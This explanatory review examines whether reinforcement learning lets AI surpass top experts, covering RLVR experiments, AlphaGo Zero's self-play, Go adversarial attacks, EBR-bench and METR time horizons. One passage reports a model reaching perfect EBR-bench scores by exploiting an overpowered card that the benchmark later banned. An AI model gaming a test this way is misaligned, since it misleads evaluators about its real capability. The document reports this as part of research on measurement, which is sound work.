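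When the limit was tight, finishing within it accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models closed most of that gap when the limit was raised. When the limit was already high enough, the gain came from being right more often. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five held up after further attempts and a reading of the answers. On a sample of problems where a trained model did better, the starting model's attempts always included the decisive step too, but often failed to carry it through.

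Yang's starting models had already been trained to reason at length, many of them on stronger models' solutions, so they may have had less left to discover than a freshly pretrained model. The main physics set also contained only problems that a model of this kind could sometimes solve, but a separate set without that filter gave almost the same result, with a reach of at most 1.8 points.

Other researchers have found larger gains in tasks that pretraining covers poorly. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a vision-language model to find its way through mazes. The base model never solved a maze of five or more steps with at least two turns, even in 512 attempts. After training, the model could manage about six steps, up from two, and solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns.

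Two reports from March 2026 describe similar progress on more practical tasks. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent on multi-step knowledge tasks, and the agent's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's best in sixteen. In *PRISM* (2026), a model gradually learned to solve programming problems on which its success rate had been zero. These results are weaker evidence of new ability, because a base model can fail many times by chance. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 19% chance of failing sixteen times in a row, and Yue and colleagues often had to go well beyond sixteen attempts before the base model caught up.

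Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by building puzzles in which they could check every step. Each puzzle is a string of letters, and the rules let a player replace certain groups of letters with a single letter. They pretrained a small network from scratch on chains of single replacements, then rewarded it only for reducing a string to the right final letter. Because the length of the answer was limited, the network could not finish the harder puzzles one replacement at a time.

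The pretrained network solved none of the 32 puzzles at the two hardest levels, though it had 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge replacements, so if the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, it could turn *bae* directly into *a*. At first it nearly always used single replacements. Merged replacements became common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single ones by about round 12,500, as the network found new shortcuts and reused old ones.

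The same thing happened when Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, to simplify logical circuits. The starting model rarely solved circuits too long to handle one step at a time, even in 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Every success used at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, the model also correctly applied a shortcut that it had never needed in training, so it had not merely memorised a list.

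These procedures are new, but the length limit made them necessary. With a longer limit, the starting models might have solved more of the same problems slowly, and Yang would then count part of the gain as finishing. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out, using chess as an example, that people also become experts partly by learning to treat several steps as one. Their experiments show a model acquiring that kind of skill from rewards alone, but not discovering a rule that its pretraining lacked.

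### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the conflict disappears when researchers control how hard the practice problems are. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on problems from different difficulty ranges, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

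On problems of the length seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the score on one attempt but not on 128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, it raised the score on 128 attempts by as much as 42 percentage points when the model practiced on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. Practice on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, helped much less. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the range where practice helped most the model's "edge of competence".

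The arithmetic of a common training method, GRPO, explains why practice has to be neither too easy nor too hard. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

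Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this fact to design a better training method. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find problems near the limit of its ability. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, then went back to reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 on competition mathematics by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8.

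The small number of worked solutions is encouraging, but somebody still had to supply them. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that examples mattered more than rewards. On a test of diagnosing faults in AI training runs, a model that learned from 1,200 correct solutions scored 0.785 on the hard problems. Reinforcement learning alone left the base model's score of 0.31 almost unchanged, but that trial lasted only 15 steps and is weak evidence about longer training. In their main study, reinforcement learning after the examples added only a modest amount. Most of the remaining mistakes were the same on every attempt, so the method had few differences between attempts to learn from. Beyond the level of the best experts, no human can write the missing solutions.

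Gains and losses can also cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training rather than only the total solved. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model could. When the researchers restricted training to the hardest group of problems, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. A fall in the total is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new.

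The gains from training also depend on how the new problems differ from the practised ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that a model needed the answer to one to start the other. Practice on these pairs raised a four-billion-weight model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%. *OMEGA* (2025), however, tested problems that required a different strategy from the one practised, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Current training seems much better at teaching models to extend and combine known methods than at teaching them to find the unfamiliar approaches that open problems may require, though the models in these experiments were far weaker than today's best.

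Pretraining also has to include the right examples. In the letter puzzles, shortcuts emerged reliably only if the network had seen long runs of replacements in pretraining, rather than the same number scattered about. Zhang, Neubig and Yue moved their arithmetic problems from one setting to another, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, and included the second setting in the reinforcement learning. The models still failed if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the relevant pretraining examples, but at 1% they learned even the longest problems.

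By late 2026, few of these researchers defended a simple yes or no answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a consensus that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests the question may have no single answer, and tries to predict how much a base model could gain from measurements taken beforehand. Yue and colleagues' finding has held up well for ordinary training on familiar kinds of problems, but not as a general rule about reinforcement learning.

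A model might still surpass the best experts by practising on progressively harder problems. As it improves, it can sometimes solve problems that were once beyond it, and it can practise on those next. In Go, self-play raised the difficulty automatically because the program's opponent improved along with it. In mathematics or programming, someone has to supply problems with no large gaps in difficulty. None of the experiments here followed such a sequence beyond what human experts can do, and most used models with no more than 32 billion parameters and far less training than developers give their leading systems.

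### From checkable tasks to other work

There is good evidence that skills carry over from one checkable subject to another. Nearly all the models in Yang's comparison had practised mostly on mathematics, with little or no physics. The 16 whose starting models usually finished in time all became more reliable at physics, but the average gain was only about 3 percentage points.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how training transfers to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of the same four-billion-weight base model with the same method, using 5,000 prompts for each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on ordinary requests and rewarded by a second model that had learned to predict which answers people prefer.

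Practising mathematics helped with conversation, but much less than practising conversation did. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of another model, the base model won 4% of the time, the mathematics-trained copy 30% and the conversation-trained copy 61%. A model that had practised on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, also won 30% of the time, so adding more of these questions did not close the gap.

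Transfer from conversation to mathematics was surprisingly strong. The conversation-trained copy scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, against 79.8% for the mathematics-trained copy and 71.6% for the base model. On harder competition problems, it scored 11.7%, against 14.3% for the mathematics-trained copy. Both copies also improved greatly at programming, which neither had practised much. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model of human preferences may have learned something about correctness and good reasoning.

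This is useful for developers who want one training method for many kinds of work, and it suggests that the lack of a checker is less of an obstacle to reaching competence. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can surpass the best experts, because a model of typical human preferences set the rewards for conversation and another language model judged the results. Both could miss the difference between a good specialist's answer and the best one.

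## Games: how machines passed the world champions

Games are the clearest cases of machines passing the best experts, because a machine can play a world champion directly and the result is clear. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, a year after an earlier version had lost to him.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. It followed many possible sequences of moves and scored the position at the end of each with a formula IBM's engineers had built from human chess knowledge. It then worked backwards, assuming each player would choose the best move. Claude Shannon had described this approach in 1950. IBM's team added special chips and years of refinement, but no new principle.

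The formula evaluated positions much more crudely than Kasparov did, but Deep Blue compensated by examining far more of them. So a system can start from what people know and surpass them through computation, and the averaging proof for imitators doesn't cover this case. Deep Blue's one-point win over six games is weak evidence that it was reliably better than Kasparov, but in 2006 a program on a personal computer beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2.

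Go took much longer because it has far more possible moves and nobody could write a good formula for who is ahead. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted the difficulty in 1965, calling the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" (quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). From 2006, programs improved by playing out many random games from a position and concentrating on the moves that did best. Even then, top professionals could give the best programs a three-stone head start and still win, according to the University of Alberta's course notes, *AlphaGo*.

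DeepMind's AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search procedure. DeepMind trained the first network on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. The second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, 4–1. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Imitation alone would almost never have produced that move, but the search selected it. Neural networks, reinforcement learning and this kind of search all existed before AlphaGo, and DeepMind's achievement was to make them work together.

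### How self-play produces a better teacher

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It began with a network that knew nothing about good play. For any position, the network gives a probability to each move and estimates who will win. Before choosing a move, the program explores about 1,600 continuations, at each point following the move with the highest value of

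*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average result the search has found for the move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has spent 100 tries on a familiar move with a probability of 60%. That move's bonus is about 0.06, while an untried move with a probability of 5% has a bonus of 0.5. The search will try the unusual move, and if it leads to good positions, *Q* rises and the search keeps returning to it.

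If the unusual move ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 tries, the search has given it a share of 75%, against the network's original 5%. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where π is each move's share of the search, *p* is the network's probability for that move, *z* is the actual result of the game and *v* is the result the network predicted. The network therefore learns to guess at once what the search took 1,600 tries to find. The next search starts from the improved network, looks at better moves and produces a better target again.

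Search plays better than the network alone because it applies the network's judgement to later positions, where the consequences of a mistake are easier to see. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of about 5,200 with search but only about 3,100 without it, a difference comparable to that between a chess grandmaster and a beginner. The results of finished games expose the network's errors, since a network that consistently misjudges a type of position will predict the wrong winner. Because its opponent is always equally strong, the program keeps both winning and losing.

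After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any human, it won 155 games and lost six.

Using search to train the network that guides it is the strongest candidate in this history for a conceptual breakthrough. But mathematicians had been improving strategies in a similar way, by alternately evaluating and revising them, since the 1960s. The new method removed the need for human examples, but AlphaGo had already beaten Lee without it.

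### How far professionals were from the limit

AlphaGo Zero's network picked the same move as a human professional in only about half of positions. Leech argues in *A ceiling for human expertise* that even the best players therefore choose a worse move at least half the time. Go has few rules and gives quick, objective feedback, so people should learn it unusually well. Leech concludes that experts in more complicated fields probably make suboptimal decisions at least as often.

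But a different move isn't necessarily worse. The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale points out in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that early in a game there are almost always more than ten moves about equally good. Strong players often disagree with one another. Even the original AlphaGo's imitation network, which DeepMind trained to predict human moves, was right only 57% of the time on its test games. Agreement of about 50% is therefore not far below what a good predictor of human moves can achieve.

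A program's progress during training is better evidence. Facebook AI (2019) found that its program ELF OpenGo levelled off at predicting professionals' moves in the first tenth of training but kept getting stronger. An earlier version had already beaten four top-30 professionals 20–0. Evidently, much of what the program learned about Go did not make it play more like a professional.

Handicaps show the size of the gap more directly. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that the program FineArt gives professionals a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, and still wins roughly 90% of games. Before AlphaGo, professionals gave programs the head start.

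In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, played the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor and won 2–1. He won the last game by 11.5 points, so he had lost only about 7 points of his opening lead. Morse calls the margin absurd, but does not really believe that Shin could have come close in an even game. KataGo's special settings for handicap games were turned down, and the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that it had only 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours.

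Morse thinks that Shin calculated at least as well as KataGo in all three games. KataGo's great advantage was judging which of several complicated positions was best. This is the reverse of Deep Blue, which won by out-calculating a human who had better judgement.

Professionals have studied with programs like KataGo for years, so their play gives some idea of whether people can learn that judgement. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) scored each human move as 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it lost compared with the move the program rated best. They found that play had improved since such programs appeared, and attributed the improvement to greater novelty. But they considered only the first 60 moves, because an earlier study had found no improvement after that. tuesdaybornwhale thinks that players have mostly memorised the programs' openings, and that the decisive choices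 come later. Shin Jinseo relied on memory in this way in his second game, when he steered KataGo into a long, complicated corner sequence that he had already studied using KataGo.

### Which other fields are like games

Go and chess have exact rules, every game has a clear result, and a computer can simulate games with very little computation. Formal mathematics and much programming share these features but have no built-in opponent.

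A good simulator can bring some physical skills into this group. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone's controller largely in simulation, corrected the simulator with data from real flights, and raced the drone against three human champions. The drone won 15 of 25 races. The controller had practised on the same fixed course, so it demonstrated a narrower skill than a champion pilot's.

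A simulator and clear winners do not guarantee success. The war game StarCraft II has both, but each side sees only part of the map and has an enormous choice of actions, so practice covers much less of what can happen. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described in 2019, learned the game from human matches and then from a league of copies of itself. It was better than 99.8% of ranked players but did not surpass the very best.

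### Flaws in superhuman programs

Even in Go, millions of practice games leave large gaps in a program's play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, rewarding it only for winning. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

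The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: extra training on positions of this kind, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. KataGo's developers have also found weaknesses that don't involve an attacker. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, earlier programs failed almost completely on a famous problem from the old Japanese collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, because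 their general knowledge was of little use for the problem's unusual shapes.

KataGo is still superhuman at Go against opponents who try to play well in the usual way, but not against anyone who has studied its flaws. Anyone who calls a system superhuman should therefore say who chooses the cases it faces. Criminals choose the cases that a fraud detection system faces, for example, and they will keep using any trick that works.

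### General models at games

Language models can become very strong at chess if developers train them for it. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on board games that reached grandmaster level while searching about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster. General models have been much weaker. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general models on Google's Kaggle platform, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, estimated its rating at about 1200. That result is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to today's models. A model that can run programs can also use Stockfish, so its unaided play matters mainly as a test of what it learned from general training.

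Chess is also too familiar to be a good test of learning something new. To test that, Epoch AI's EBR-bench uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. A model gets the rulebook, a list of cards and a map, and repeatedly plays the opening part of the game, which takes a person two to four hours. It can keep notes, but its weights do not change. Only the last few playthroughs count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment. The highest possible score is 21 objectives.

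The first results, published in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three did far worse than an experienced human, who scored 20. The models kept returning to a few similar decks of cards, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost about 2.1 cards a round to "fatigue", against 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. An expert's strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide that Epoch AI wrote later helped more.

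Scores soon rose, and by October Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human in Epoch AI's trials had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid most of the skills the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which now gives new models' scores without the card, reports that frontier models average above the median human and occasionally match the top one. Epoch AI recruited only 15 people for comparison, through its researchers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out.

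High scores could still come from better initial play rather than from learning. To separate the two, Epoch AI compared models that had ten playthroughs with models that had only two and had to score well immediately. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Humans may have less of an advantage than the title suggests, because Epoch AI measured human improvement from early games that the players knew would not count.

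Within months of the July result, newer models were learning on the job by using their notes, while their weights stayed fixed. The July result had looked like strong evidence that models with fixed weights could not do this. Hassabis considers changing the weights on the job an unsolved problem, but these models learned without it. However, ten playthroughs is very little experience, and notes may not be enough to match the decades of experience that the best experts in most fields have.

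Top players can still be far ahead of general AI models in better-known games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from October on Slay the Spire, a popular single-player card game. Over six months, the best general models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. On the hardest setting of the game's 2026 sequel, which the models had much less information about, Astra won 35% and top players about 95%. Both games have exact rules and clear results, and developers can run them on a computer as often as they like, so specialised training would probably close much of the gap without a new principle of learning.

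## Benchmarks with human scores: progress across model generations

Few fields have a champion whom a machine can play against, so researchers mostly compare AI with experts by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that both models and people can attempt. Benchmark results are one of the main arguments that present methods can go further. Researchers keep building tests from tasks that current models fail, and within a few years newer models, made by much the same methods, do well on them. On several tests, models have scored well above the people who took them. Scores should have levelled off near the human ones if imitating people set a firm limit.

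### Four hard tests

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023 as a science exam that a clever non-expert could not pass even with a search engine. People who had PhDs or were pursuing them wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered 39% correctly, while random guessing would get 25%.

Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a score of 81.2% for experts answering in their own fields and 69.7% for PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% in September 2024, above the recruited experts but below the other group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed both groups in March 2025 with 84%, and by the summer of 2026 the best score was 94.6%.

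The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, when models were already getting nearly full marks on older exams. Almost a thousand specialists wrote questions on subjects from ancient languages to advanced mathematics, and the organisers kept only those that the leading models of the time got wrong. Models scored below 10% at first. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The exam has no standard human score, because nobody knows enough subjects to take the whole exam. Some of its answers may also be wrong. The research group FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers in chemistry and biology.

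Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When it appeared in November 2024, no model solved more than 2%. By August 2025, Epoch AI had measured 19% for GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. In December, OpenAI reported 40% for GPT-5.2. That score is higher than the 35% that the human teams at MIT solved collectively, but the teams worked on only 23 of the problems, so the comparison is rough.

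The ARC-AGI tests are different because ordinary people do well on them. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, which he thought mattered more than accumulated skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the average test-taker solves about 60% of the puzzles, and a panel of people solved nearly all of them. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

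ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. People could solve all of them, but leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in a newsletter, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

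ARC-AGI compares AI with ordinary adults, so a high score does not show how AI compares with the best experts. It is relevant to whether AI needs a new idea, because sceptics used to cite the puzzles as the clearest example of a problem that larger models and more data would not solve. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length have now largely solved the second version and made rapid progress on the third. However, the puzzles have checkable answers, and developers can generate as many similar ones as they want for practice. The progress is therefore better evidence that the puzzles were not the obstacle sceptics suspected than that models now learn new things as people do.

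### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI finds that most individual benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. To track progress for longer, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks.

The index assumes that each model has one level of capability, *C*, and each benchmark one level of difficulty, *D*. The expected score is

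score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is a number for each benchmark that sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above that level should score 73% and one 30 points above it 95%. A program looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. Models that have taken several tests link them together, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no test in common.

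Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, above the earlier trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. Some of the apparent speed reflects which skills developers have worked on. Epoch AI found signs that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, the subjects where answers are easiest to check.

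The points on the index also have no fixed meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares them with degrees Celsius. A degree is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability scale is the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. A higher score is still decent evidence that one model is better than another, but much weaker evidence of how much better it is or whether progress is speeding up.

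### Measuring tasks by the time people need

METR, the evaluation group that timed skilled professionals on software tasks, uses a unit that is easier to grasp. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs a model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

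log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The chance is 50% when *a* = *b* × log₂(*t*), so the horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*. If *a*/*b* is 7 and *t* is in minutes, the horizon is 128 minutes. If *b* is 0.6, the same model would succeed on about 35% of tasks that take humans 256 minutes.

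The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

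METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models' time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year. The best public models reached time horizons of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already reported the tenfold rate but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November.

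Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this forecast already looked much too low, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. November's 27-hour horizon is close to the January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

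Part of the uncertainty in time horizons comes from the human completion times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that an expert supplied the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set, because METR could not get a valid measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the effect of errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 10-hour horizon could be about 4 or 23 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

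Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal steps on METR's chart are not equally hard. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

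A larger problem for comparisons with the best experts is that the time a task takes does not measure how much insight it requires. A task may take a competent programmer 30 hours because it is tedious, and an outstanding one might do it in ten. Another may need an insight that a leading specialist has in an hour and most professionals never have. METR's contractors also start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would. A long horizon therefore shows that a model can do sustained professional work, but not whether it is better or worse than the best person in the field.

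Direct comparisons are more informative. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but do worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

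Ordinary work inside AI companies also gives lower figures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. These figures are Naam's extrapolations, not METR's measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff gave the models may have been impossible for humans too, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to impossible tasks alone. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

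### Placing people on the same scale as models

Neither the Epoch index nor METR's horizon includes a level for "best expert". In its March 2026 study, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add one by entering the published test scores of different groups of people into the framework behind the Epoch index, as if each group were another model. The study placed domain experts about halfway between average people and top performers.

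Domain experts scored level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, a little below committees of experts (2.97) and far below top performers (4.53). The lab drew a straight line through the scores of the three leading models at each date. The line crossed the level of the average person in December 2022, of educated people from outside the field in February 2024, and of domain experts in May 2025. Extended forward, it reaches the level of top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

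The lab had to remove eight of its 38 benchmarks to get a sensible ranking, because with them included, average people ranked above domain experts. These eight were the tests on which people had the greatest advantage over models. They included ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense, which people find easy and models used to do badly on. They distorted the ranking because the method judges a test's difficulty largely by how models do on it, and average people had taken many of the tests that models failed, while experts had mostly taken hard science exams.

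The level for top performers rests on only two scores, both 90%. One is the top player's score on GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. The other is the score of a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on a set of school competition problems. We can infer little from either score about leading chemists, surgeons or engineers. When the lab updated its data later in the year, it moved the medallist down to the domain experts. It also reclassified an estimated score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from expert level in March to the level of a top high-school student.

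The lab's follow-up, which appeared around the start of September 2026, dropped the assumption that ability is a single number. Each model or group of people now had four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark had four weights, *w*₁ to *w*₄, for how much it depended on each of them:

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *S*(*w*₁θ₁ + *w*₂θ₂ + *w*₃θ₃ + *w*₄θ₄ − *d*)

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *S* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most. Three are scientific knowledge and reasoning, "fluid intelligence" (abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI), and agentic capabilities (long practical tasks such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index). The fourth covers older question-answering tests that recent models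 have not taken.

The best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, with probabilities of 85% to 95%. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. If the trend continued, they would reach the level of experts in spring 2027 and that of top performers by mid-2028. On long practical tasks, they had just reached the level of educated non-specialists and were projected to pass committees of experts by mid-2027.

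The new model was much better than a single scale at predicting scores the researchers had held back, but the data were thin. A table of every model and human group against every benchmark would be only 6% full, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so few scores, the program found two quite different sets of abilities that fitted the data. To get one answer, the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at every skill and that each new version of a model is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups much lower on practical tasks, which would mean that models will soon have passed all of those groups.

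The assumption about experts matters most for the puzzles, because no domain expert in the data had taken any of the three benchmarks that define that ability. Experts rank high largely because they are assumed to do at least as well as science and engineering graduates, who scored 98% on the first ARC-AGI test. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the experts' lead is inferred. The lead is also over last summer's models, which came before GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

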